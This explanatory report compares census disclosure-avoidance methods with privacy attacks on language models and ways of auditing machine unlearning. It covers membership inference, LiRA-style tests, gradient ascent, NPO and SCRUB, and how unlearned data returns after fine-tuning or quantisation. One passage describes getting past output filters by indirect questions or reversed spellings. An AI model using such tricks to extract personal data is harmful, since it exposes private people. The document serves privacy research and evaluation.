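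Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer point out that k-anonymity does not prevent attribute disclosure, because everyone in a group may have nearly the same salary. A refinement called l-diversity, in its simplest form, also requires at least $l$ different values of the sensitive field in every group. Two groups from an imaginary file show how little this can achieve:

| Group | Salaries | $k$ | $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
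| Women aged 30–39 | 41,000; 41,500; 42,000; 42,500 | 4 | 4 |
| Men aged 30–39 | 28,000; 41,000; 67,000; 67,000 | 4 | 3 |

The women's group has the higher $l$, but anyone who knows that a particular woman is in it can infer that her salary is between 41,000 and 42,500. The men's salaries are much harder to guess. A refinement called t-closeness limits how far the distribution of values in a group may differ from the distribution in the whole file. The women's group would fail this limit, but enforcing it would also weaken the link between sex, age and pay, which may be what researchers wanted to study.

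All these conditions depend on the agency knowing which fields an attacker could use. The agency can't be sure of this even for a survey with 50 questions, and it has no realistic way to know it for scraped text, where any remark about a person can serve as a quasi-identifier.

### Uniqueness in a sample and in a population

A record is a sample unique if no other record in the released file shares its combination of characteristics, and a population unique if nobody else in the population does. Let $f_j$ be the number of people in the sample with combination $j$, and $F_j$ the number in the population. An attacker who matches a known person to a record with combination $j$ is right with probability $1/F_j$.

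| Characteristics | In the sample ($f_j$) | In the population ($F_j$) | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widowed, aged 22, vet | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Widowed, aged 70, retired | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Married, aged 45, teacher | 3 | 60 | 1.7% |

Chris Skinner and Mark Elliot proposed a summary measure in 2002, the probability that a match to a sample unique is correct:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j I(f_j = 1)}{\sum_j F_j\, I(f_j = 1)},$$

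where $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here $\theta$ is 2/41, or about 5%. That sounds low, but it averages a retired widow whom 39 other people resemble with a young vet whom any acquaintance could find with certainty.

Population uniques are common. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 Census tables to estimate that five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. Latanya Sweeney had already used these three fields to find the hospital records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by matching a file without names to the Cambridge voter list. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with figures from the 2000 Census and got 63%.

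Agencies and companies have often replied that a released file is only a sample, so an apparent match may belong to someone outside it. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye tested this defence in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). They fitted a statistical model to a sample and used it to estimate how likely a given person was to be unique in the population. Across 210 populations, it separated unique people from others with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.97. The model implied that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly reidentify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete.

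To identify someone from a unique record, an attacker needs a named file with the same fields, recorded in the same way. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer note that a person's job on social media may not match the agency's occupation codes. People can also be exposed without being unique, as when a neighbour learns that one of the 40 older benefit recipients receives the benefit.

### How often a claimed match is right

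An agency that attacks its own data can measure the attack's precision directly, by counting how many of the claimed matches are correct. Suppose an attacker tries to put names to a file of 1,000 people:

| Matches the attacker claims | Claimed | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the file | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Population uniques only | 50 | 48 | 96% |

An attacker who can tell which people are likely to be unique will make only the claims in the second row, whose precision is close to the 95% that the Census Bureau's own attack reached for residents who stood out in their blocks. An agency that looked only at the first row, where the attacker is wrong more often than right, might wrongly decide that nobody could rely on the results. Precision also depends on how many people the attacker considers, which matters a lot for models.

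### Extraction and average accuracy

The nearest thing to a confirmed match in a language model is verbatim extraction. A tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage, checks whether it continues word for word, and reports the share of passages for which it does:

$$\text{extraction rate} = \frac{\text{passages reproduced}}{\text{passages tried}}.$$

If a model completes 100 of 10,000 passages, the rate is 1% whether those passages are software licences or home addresses:

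| Passages | Tried | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | 9,900 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Home addresses | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Extraction leaves little doubt about what the model revealed. But a near-zero extraction rate means only that the tester's prompts produced almost no word-for-word copies.

Membership inference can detect weaker traces. Early studies usually reported balanced accuracy, which is how often a test guesses correctly when half the records were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows why this measure misleads by comparing two imaginary attacks with the same balanced accuracy. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody.

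| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| Members identified with certainty | 0.1% | 0% |
| Accuracy for the known 0.1% | 100% | 50.05% |

Attack B is useless in practice, while Attack A exposes the same people every time. Carlini and colleagues found the reverse problem in a real test, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model predicts it with a small error. The test had a balanced accuracy of 60% on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Yet it was right about only 48% of the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where its guesses should have been most reliable. It was right about all of the 1% with the largest errors, so it could reliably identify only photographs that had not been used in training.

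They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members a test catches, at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{\text{members flagged}}{\text{all members}}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\text{non-members flagged}}{\text{all non-members}}.$$

At an FPR of 0.1%, the 60% accurate test caught no members at all.

Even this measure can hide a person at risk if the tester pools all the records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make the point with a deliberately absurd system called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. The system betrays that person completely, but across a dataset $D$ no attack on it can do better than

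$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

With 50,000 records the advantage is at most 0.002 percentage points, and a developer could shrink it further by adding more people's data.

Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same effect. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the TPR for each image. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time when that image was in the training data. The most exposed images, the counterparts of population uniques in a census, were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a boat on land or a person labelled as a truck.

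Few developers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues needed only 64 when they inserted 500 deliberately mislabelled images, called canaries, and measured the attack on those alone. The attack's TPR on the canaries closely matched its TPR on the most exposed real image. Measuring it on the 500 most exposed real images instead gave a TPR of only 63%, because exposure fell off steeply after the first few.

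### Testing one record at a time

These experiments used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), introduced by Carlini and colleagues. The tester trains many "shadow" models, some with a given record and some without it, and measures how confidently each one predicts that record. The tester then checks which group the model under investigation more closely resembles. Because each record has its own reference values, an unusual image is not compared with easy ones.

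Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense*, adapted the attack to unlearning as U-LiRA. For each record, the tester

1. trains shadow models with the record and then unlearns it;
2. trains other shadow models without the record;
3. fits a bell curve to the confidence scores of each group, with means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_r$ and variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$;
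4. takes the score $o$ from the model under test and computes

$$p = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $o$. A value of 0.5 means that the test cannot tell whether the model unlearned the record or never saw it. Three invented records, with every standard deviation equal to 1, show what averaging does:

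| Record | Mean score without the record ($\mu_r$) | Mean score after unlearning ($\mu_u$) | Score in the tested model ($o$) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely forgotten | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Forgotten too strongly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Forgotten correctly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

On average, unlearning looks perfect, but two of the three records are easy to recognise. The second is exposed because the model does worse on it than a model never trained on it would.

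Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, then ran several unlearning methods on each classifier, using 40 random forget sets of 200 images. Against the two best methods, a test that pooled the records was right less than 55% of the time. U-LiRA, which tests each record separately, had an advantage over guessing two to three times larger. Every method also made some forgotten images easier to recognise as training data than before unlearning, and one method had this effect on nearly 70% of the retained images they examined. Unlearning one person's data can therefore expose other people who did not ask for their data to be removed.

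They also fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, including questions and answers about private facts such as Jane Doe's salary. After unlearning, U-LiRA was right at least 80% of the time for every kind of invented example except random strings. Random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but became easy to detect again as unlearning continued because the model's errors on them grew unusually large.

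#### RULI

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, object that U-LiRA mixes two questions. One is whether an outsider who sees only the unlearned model can tell that it once trained on someone's record. The other is whether the model behaves like a retrained one. Unlearning changes a model's predictions even for records it never saw, so a retrained model is the wrong reference for the outsider. Their test, RULI, adds shadow models that never saw the record but did unlearn *other* records. With $Q_u$ for models that unlearned the record, $Q_h$ for these held-out models and $Q_r$ for retrained ones, the two tests are

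$$\Lambda = \frac{p(o \mid Q_u)}{p(o \mid Q_h)} \quad\text{(privacy)}, \qquad \Psi = \frac{p(o \mid Q_u)}{p(o \mid Q_r)} \quad\text{(closeness to retraining)}.$$

For the second, the tester takes the score from the unlearned model if that model trained on the record, and from a retrained model if it did not.

They also chose their targets differently, mixing highly memorised records into a forget set with well-protected ones and measuring only the former. These figures are for CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 1%:

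| Unlearning method | Test | Records tested | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 1.13% |
| SCRUB | U-LiRA | Highly memorised | 8.6% |
| SCRUB | RULI | Random, from one class | 1.7% |
| SCRUB | RULI | Highly memorised | 11.8% |

SCRUB trains a model to depart from its old predictions on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set. Most of the increase came from the choice of records, and the new test added less. For another method, which prunes small parameters, RULI detected 1.4% of the highly memorised records in the privacy test but 23.3% in the test of closeness to retraining. A developer could therefore truthfully report that outsiders can barely detect the deleted records, but not that the model behaves as if it had been retrained.

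#### A-LiRA

The main obstacle to all of these tests is the computing time needed to train shadow models. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) reduces this time with A-LiRA, which trains one model with the image and one without it, then runs both on 100 flipped, rotated or shifted copies of the image. On CIFAR-10, A-LiRA took 0.53 GPU hours per image, compared with 4.76 for the full version of LiRA. Its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% was 10.3%, compared with 9.7% for full LiRA.

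The method saves less computation than it seems to, because Gu and colleagues still trained 500 models to estimate a separate TPR and FPR for each record. It also may not work for text, since a flipped photograph of a boat still shows the same boat, but a phone number with one digit changed belongs to somebody else. Their criteria are easier to transfer. The ratio TPR/FPR for every deleted record should fall after unlearning, and for a model trained with differential privacy, $\ln(\mathrm{TPR}/\mathrm{FPR})$ for every retained record should stay below ε. In differentially private models with ε set at 2 and 6, all the deleted records became safer, but some retained ones exceeded the limit.

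### Rare area codes in language models

Most unlearning studies choose their forget sets at random, so they rarely include the records that are hardest to forget. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using the Enron emails. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the emails and Allentown's, 484, appears once, so a random forget set will almost never contain the Allentown number.

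Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, then asked several unlearning methods to remove 1% of them. They built the forget set in three ways. One was random. Another used the same random emails, but with every area code replaced by the rarest, so that any difference had to come from the code. The third consisted of real emails with the least common codes. They scored each method by how far a membership test's AUC on the unlearned model differed from its AUC on a retrained model:

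$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Zero means that the test does equally well on both models. A negative score means that the model has forgotten too strongly. For GPT-2, with a test based on prediction error, the scores were:

| Forget set | Before unlearning | After SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| Random emails | 0.190 | 0.167 |
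| Same emails with the rarest code | 0.283 | 0.251 |
| Real emails with rare codes | 0.340 | 0.321 |

Changing only the area code to a rare one raised the score after SCRUB by 50%, and real emails with rare area codes scored 92% higher than random emails. Much of the gap existed before unlearning because the model had memorised rare details more strongly. SCRUB also reduced the score less for emails with rare codes, by about 6% compared with 12% for random emails.

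Across three membership tests and three kinds of detail (phone numbers, email domains and the year of a court judgment), the leak was at least 20% larger for rare records in almost all cases. Some of the exceptions were on Llama-2. With gradient ascent, the prediction-error test gave −0.562 for random emails and −0.464 for those with rare codes, so the random emails were farther from the retrained model. "Minority" here means any group that is rare in the data. The study did not test ethnic or religious groups, but the mechanism would apply to them wherever their names, places or circumstances are rare in the training text.

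### One deleted record in 101

A test that catches many deleted records can still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose that an attacker has 101 records, of which a developer deleted one, and a test with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5%. On average the test flags half a deleted record and five of the other 100, so it is right about 0.5 flags in 5.5, or 9%. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates that the developer deleted, the general formula is

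$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

| Deleted records among the candidates | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 101 | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 1 in 101 | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 5% | 91% |

A developer can fairly cite the 9% as evidence that the test poses little threat if the worry is someone who searches a large list, with no other information, for everyone who requested deletion. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) consider such unbalanced lists more realistic than the equal split used in most research. But they also built an attack that reached high precision on lists where other attacks looked ineffective, so one test's poor result doesn't rule out a better test.

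The 9% figure can be much too low when the attacker is interested in one person. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives the example of someone who knows that an acquaintance took part in one of two medical studies and has access to models trained on each. The odds are even before any test. A reporter who has heard a credible rumour that a politician had a record deleted also starts with a far better chance than 1 in 101. A flag multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR, which is 10 here, so odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 10 (9%), while even odds become 10 to 1 (91%).

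Low precision is also little comfort to the five people the test wrongly flags. The 50% is an average, and the TPR may be close to 100% for the owner of a rare record, as it was for the most exposed image in CIFAR-10.

### The measure that transfers best

Of the measures above, the best one for an unlearning claim is the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate for the most exposed records in the forget set. It corresponds to precision among population uniques in a census. Minimum counts and k-anonymity need a list of cells or quasi-identifiers, which a model does not have, and extraction rates cover only what the model repeats. A developer cannot improve the result by adding well-protected records to the test, and computing it does not require guessing how many records an attacker will consider. Given a prior probability that a record was used in training, a reader can convert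 the two rates into precision.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, that the TPR is ill-suited to finding badly unlearned records and that a full AUC is better, because a high TPR may only show that a test recognises the retained records. This objection holds when the tester treats the retained records as the members to detect, but not when, as in U-LiRA and RULI, the members are the deleted records and the comparison group is records the model never saw.

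A low TPR is weaker evidence than a high one. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that a model represents unlearned records differently from records it never saw, so a test that fails to recognise them as members does not show that the model forgot them. Anyone reporting a TPR should therefore name the attack, records and reference models used.

The test also needs enough trials. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number of models multiplied by the number of test records must be well above 1,000. Testing one person's record would therefore mean training thousands of models, which no developer will do for a deletion request. A more practical option is to test a few hundred similarly rare records together, but the person who asked would then receive a figure for the group rather than for their own record.

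## Suppression, coarsening and swapping, and their counterparts in models

The US Census Bureau has protected people its tables would expose by withholding numbers (suppression), publishing less detail (coarsening) and exchanging household records between areas before tabulating them (swapping). Model developers have rough equivalents of all three. Output filters and trained refusals resemble suppression, and stripping personal details from training text resembles coarsening. Unlearning algorithms that need less computation resemble swapping, because both alter a product without any stated limit on how much of the original remains.

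### Withholding a cell

*Tabular Statistical Disclosure Control* (Dulá, Fagan and Massell, 2004) illustrates suppression with a table of three products in three regions. The cell containing 32 might be sensitive, for example because one firm accounts for most of that amount.

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | All products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 11 | 15 | 19 | 45 |
| Region B | 21 | 20 | 9 | 50 |
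| Region C | 23 | 35 | 32 | 90 |
| All regions | 55 | 70 | 60 | 185 |

If the agency withholds only the 32, anyone can recover it from its row, since 90 − 23 − 35 = 32, or from its column, since 60 − 19 − 9 = 32. So the agency has to hide another number in that row and another in that column. Readers could still recover the first of these from its column and the second from its row, so the agency has to hide a fourth number. The Census Bureau prints the letter D in the hidden cells.

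| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | All products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 11 | D | D | 45 |
| Region B | 21 | 20 | 9 | 50 |
| Region C | 23 | D | D | 90 |
| All regions | 55 | 70 | 60 | 185 |

Statisticians call the 32 a primary suppression and the other three complementary suppressions. Readers cannot tell which is which, but they can still narrow down the values. If the sensitive number is $x$, the totals make the other three $51 - x$ (Product 3, Region A), $67 - x$ (Product 2, Region C) and $x - 17$ (Product 2, Region A). Since none of these can be negative, $x$ lies between 17 and 51. The nearer end of that range, 17, is 15 below the true value, a difference of about 47%. An agency compares this percentage with a secret minimum and hides different cells if the percentage is too low.

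The range holds only for an attacker who knows nothing beyond the table. If a single firm makes all of Product 2 in Region A, it knows that cell's value is 15, so it can solve $x - 17 = 15$ and learn that $x$ is 32.

Real tables share totals with many other tables, and McKenna and Haubach (2019), in *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, call it practically impossible to choose complementary suppressions correctly by hand. The Bureau uses software that solves the equations for all the linked tables together. Abowd and Hawes note that this provably protects the primary suppressions against subtraction if one calculation covers every table the agency will release. If the agency processes two sets of tables separately, the proof holds for neither.

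The main objection to suppression is how much it removes. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), applying the 1980 rules to the 2010 Census would have left more than 80% of blocks, block groups and tracts without any data in two tables that states need for redistricting. In the remaining block tables, primary suppression alone would have removed about 8% of the cells. Suppression also mostly affects data on small places and small groups, so the remaining numbers give a skewed picture of the population.

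### Output filters and trained refusals

An output filter checks text that a model has already generated, either against a list of blocked strings or with a second model trained to recognise certain content. It then shows the answer to the user or replaces it with a refusal. An input filter checks the user's prompt in the same way. A developer can also write an instruction into the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every conversation, though Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise. A trained refusal needs no separate filter, because the developer trains the model further on examples that pair questions about Susan with answers that decline to discuss her.

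A filter may block the answer to "Where does Susan live?" while the model still tells users who lives at 12 Elm Street, or spells out Susan's address backwards. Users can work out her address from these answers, just as they can work out a firm's withheld cell from the row and column totals. To protect the address properly, the developer would have to block every combination of answers that reveals it. The Census Bureau can do this for a table because it can write down every sum, but nobody can list every way to work out an address from a model's answers.

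A refusal can also draw attention to the person it protects. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. Both had complained publicly about false statements by the chatbot. The block also affected anyone else with the same name. An agency avoids drawing attention to sensitive cells because its complementary suppressions look the same as the primary ones. The closest equivalent for a model is to refuse to give out any private person's home address, which doesn't reveal who asked for protection.

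### Grouping ages

Coarsening keeps a cell in the table but makes it describe more people. Suppose six children live on a census block, aged 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. A school district wants to know how many are four, because they will start kindergarten next year.

| Published ages | Counts | Children alone in their category | What the district learns about four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single years | 1 at each of six ages | 6 | Exactly 1 |
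| 0–4 and 5–9 | 3 and 3 | 0 | Between 0 and 3 |
| 0–9 | 6 | 0 | Between 0 and 6 |

Reporting ages in five-year groups hides each child's exact age, but the district can no longer plan for this block. It could combine many blocks and apply a typical age pattern, which would work well for the whole district but badly for a school that serves only a few streets.

The protection also weakens when the agency adds another characteristic. If the under-fives are two girls and a boy, a table by age group and sex makes the boy unique again. Across the country, 57% of people in 2010 were unique in their block by sex, single year of age, race and ethnicity, compared with 44% by sex and age alone. If two tables group the same ages differently, subtracting one from the other can isolate a single person.

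The Bureau's rules for coarsening are quite specific. McKenna and Haubach list several for microdata and custom tables:

- A category in public microdata, such as an occupation, must contain at least 10,000 people nationwide. Otherwise the Bureau merges it with another.
- Very high ages and incomes are cut off at a ceiling, known as a top-code, which must cover at least three people. The Bureau can replace the values above it with the ceiling or with their own average.
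- In custom tables from the 2000 and 2010 censuses, every count from 1 to 7 becomes 4, and larger counts go to the nearest multiple of 5.

Under the last rule, a reader cannot tell a count of one widow from a count of seven, but the rounded cells no longer add up to the published total. By contrast, sdctools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a European handbook, notes that grouping categories leaves the remaining counts true and consistent and is easy to explain, but protects less than other methods when used alone. The Commerce Department's 2026 order now leaves the Bureau with grouping and rounding as its main tools.

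### Scrubbing personal details from training text

A developer can coarsen text before training a model on it. Software called a tagger searches each document for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and deletes them or replaces them with something more general. "Dr Maria Lopez, a heart surgeon in Duluth" might become "a doctor in Minnesota". The model cannot memorise the original sentence because it never trains on it.

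Lukas, Salem and colleagues tested this defence in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), using versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on court cases, health-related text and emails. They found that scrubbing reduces leaks but does not prevent them. Taggers miss some details, and a tagger strict enough to catch nearly everything would remove much of the text's value for training. Their attacks also show that blanking out a name may offer little protection. If a published court judgment omits a defendant's name, but the name appears elsewhere in the model's training data, an attacker can use the model to find the name that best completes the sentence.

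Scrubbing has no equivalent of the 10,000-person rule. The Bureau counts how many surgeons there are in the country, but a tagger treats "Duluth" as a place and "heart surgeon" as ordinary words, and has no information about how many people fit both. Text also contains identifying details that belong to no standard category. A tagger that looks for names and numbers will leave in a remark that someone once kept a llama in the school playground, although everyone in the town knows who it was.

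Scrubbing also comes too late for most deletion requests, because it does not change a model that already exists. It is useful mainly as a precaution that reduces the number of requests a developer must handle later.

### Exchanging households

When the Bureau swapped households in 2000 and 2010, nearly every household had some chance of selection. That chance was higher if the household's combination of characteristics was unique on its block, if nobody else on the block shared a member's race, or if the block was small. The Bureau then looked in another nearby area for a household with the same numbers of people and adults, and exchanged the two households' locations in the data.

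Suppose an Asian couple with one child live on a block of ten people where everyone else is White. The Bureau swaps their household's record with that of a White couple with one child on a larger block in the same county.

| | Small block, before | Small block, after | Large block, before | Large block, after | Both blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Adults | 7 | 7 | 28 | 28 | 35 |
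| White | 7 | 10 | 30 | 27 | 37 |
| Asian | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

Swapping keeps the numbers of residents and adults exact on every block, and it keeps every count exact for an area that contains both swapped homes. Race, exact age, sex and family relationships can all be wrong at block level. For example, *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, published by the Population Reference Bureau, reports that the 2010 Census exchanged the White husband and wife who lived on Liberty Island in New York with an Asian household, so anyone who looked the couple up in the tables would have got their race wrong.

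Swapping protects people by making small counts uncertain. The Bureau warned users not to assume that a count of one or two in a table described real people. It could not use swapping for nursing homes, prisons and dormitories, because moving a nursing home resident into a dormitory would create an implausible record. For people in these places, it replaced the revealing answers with values from a statistical model.

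The Bureau kept the share of households it swapped and the full matching rules secret. *The Impact of De-Identification on Single-Year-of-Age Counts in the U.S. Census* (2023) explains that publishing the rates would make reidentification easier, and cites conversations that put the national rate at roughly 2% to 4%. An attacker who knew that only 3% of households like a given one had been swapped could be 97% confident in a match, while one who thought the rate might be 50% would have much less reason to trust it.

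### How the cheaper unlearning algorithms work

The unlearning algorithms closest to swapping change how a trained model responds to the forgotten records and leave everything else roughly as it was. Developers call them heuristic because they rest on experiments and judgement. Three of them account for much of the unlearning research on language models and image classifiers.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in small steps that reduce the loss, which is the model's error in predicting a text. Gradient ascent takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction, using only the forget set:

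$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Jang, Yoon and colleagues applied it to language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). It is quick, because the forget set is small, but it has no natural stopping point. The loss on a text to which the model gives probability $p$ is $-\ln p$. A phone number with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. The loss can keep rising for ever, and long before then the steps start to damage the model's general command of language. That is how some of the models in Gulati and Wunder's experiments lost most of their ability to predict text.

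**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) adds a brake. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Negative Preference Optimization* from a training method that shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. NPO has only the worse answers, which are the forget set. It compares the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the current model gives a forgotten text with the probability $\pi_0$ that the original model gave it, and minimises

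$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, where $\beta$ controls how sharply the brake acts. The effect is to multiply each gradient ascent step by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$ and $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_0$, the weight is $2r/(1+r)$:

| Probability compared with the original model ($r$) | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO |
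|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.02 |

NPO almost stops lowering a text's probability once the text has become a hundred times less likely. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' experiments on the TOFU benchmark, which uses fictitious authors, models kept their general abilities for much longer with NPO than with gradient ascent. But because the reduction is relative to the starting point, a phone number that the original model gave with near certainty may still be far more likely than a random one.

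**SCRUB**, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, uses two copies of the original model. One copy, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, goes through these steps:

1. On the forget set, the developer adjusts the student so that its predictions move away from the teacher's.
2. On the retain set, the developer adjusts it to agree with the teacher and with the correct answers.
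3. The developer alternates between the two, because each undoes some of the other's work, and finishes with the retain set.

If $d$ measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, the procedure minimises

$$\alpha\, d(D_r) + \gamma\, L(D_r) - d(D_f),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of the retain set. Moving too far from the teacher can make a forgotten record conspicuous, so a version for privacy requests goes back to a saved copy of the student. It picks the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to its error on similar data that the model never saw.

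All three algorithms resemble swapping in that the developer tries to preserve accuracy on the retained data, as the Bureau preserves block totals, and accepts changes elsewhere. In each case somebody chooses the settings by judgement and then checks the result. The comparison fails in several places, though. The Bureau's totals stay exactly right by design, while accuracy on retained data is only approximately preserved, and Bogen and colleagues warn that unlearning can change answers to seemingly unrelated questions. Swapping also gives nearly everyone a chance of being moved, so a strange record may belong to anybody, whereas unlearning targets the records of people who asked for it, so an unusually bad prediction can reveal who they were.

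The methods also differ in what they substitute for the truth. The tables for Liberty Island described a plausible household that lived somewhere else, so a reader had no reason to doubt them. Gradient ascent and NPO only make the true answer less likely and don't control what the model produces instead. Methods that train a model on invented substitute answers are closer to swapping, but they make the model produce false statements about a real person.

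### Whether suppressed knowledge comes back

When the Bureau swaps a household, its members no longer appear in the published table for their block, and further processing of that table cannot recover them. A model, by contrast, may still hold a person's phone number in its parameters after it stops outputting it. Research since 2024 has mostly found that heuristic unlearning leaves much of the knowledge it targets in the parameters.

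Showing this takes care, because training a model on the forgotten facts may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that nobody could infer from them. If the model recovers the facts it was not retrained on, they must have been in it already. For facts that models had learned in their original training, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning.

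Further training can bring back unlearned material even when the new training text does not come from the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a small amount of loosely related text was enough. After training on general information about the Harry Potter series, a model that had supposedly unlearned the books reproduced passages word for word. Results for personal data are less uniform. In the 2026 experiments on the Enron emails, later fine-tuning brought back about half of the private details that one method had removed.

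Sometimes recovery requires no training. Developers often round a model's parameters (quantisation) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's abilities make only small changes, which rounding can erase. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.412 to 0.405, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 in both cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that methods of this kind left on average 21% of the targeted knowledge in the model before rounding and 83% after rounding to four binary digits. The person who rounds the model might not know that it had been through unlearning.

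In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to adjusting outputs. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted data, which is close to the ideal that approximate methods aim for, but a few steps of further training undid the result. When they instead trained a new model from random parameters to imitate an unlearned one, it learned the wanted behaviour without most of the unwanted knowledge. This is a teacher-student method like SCRUB, but the student does not start as a copy of the teacher, and the method takes far more computing.

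Leaving material out before training seems to last longer than suppressing it afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times better than models treated after training. The filtered models could still use the information if a prompt supplied it.

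Most of this evidence concerns hazardous knowledge, books and invented facts, and the proportions may be quite different for one person's phone number. Nearly all the tests also require the model's parameters or permission to train it further, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's chatbot cannot run most of them. But a developer who publishes a model openly cannot prevent any of them.

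### Protections that depend on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard the Bureau should have kept secret only which households it had swapped, but it also withheld the swap rate and the matching rules. It did not publish the size of the errors that swapping caused either, so demographers could not allow for them in their calculations.

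Secrecy also stopped outsiders from checking whether the method worked. The Bureau learned how little swapping had protected the 2010 data only when its own staff attacked the tables. Abowd and Hawes raise the possibility, which they did not test, that an attacker could undo swaps despite the secrecy by comparing neighbouring blocks with commercial data on the ages and sexes of household members.

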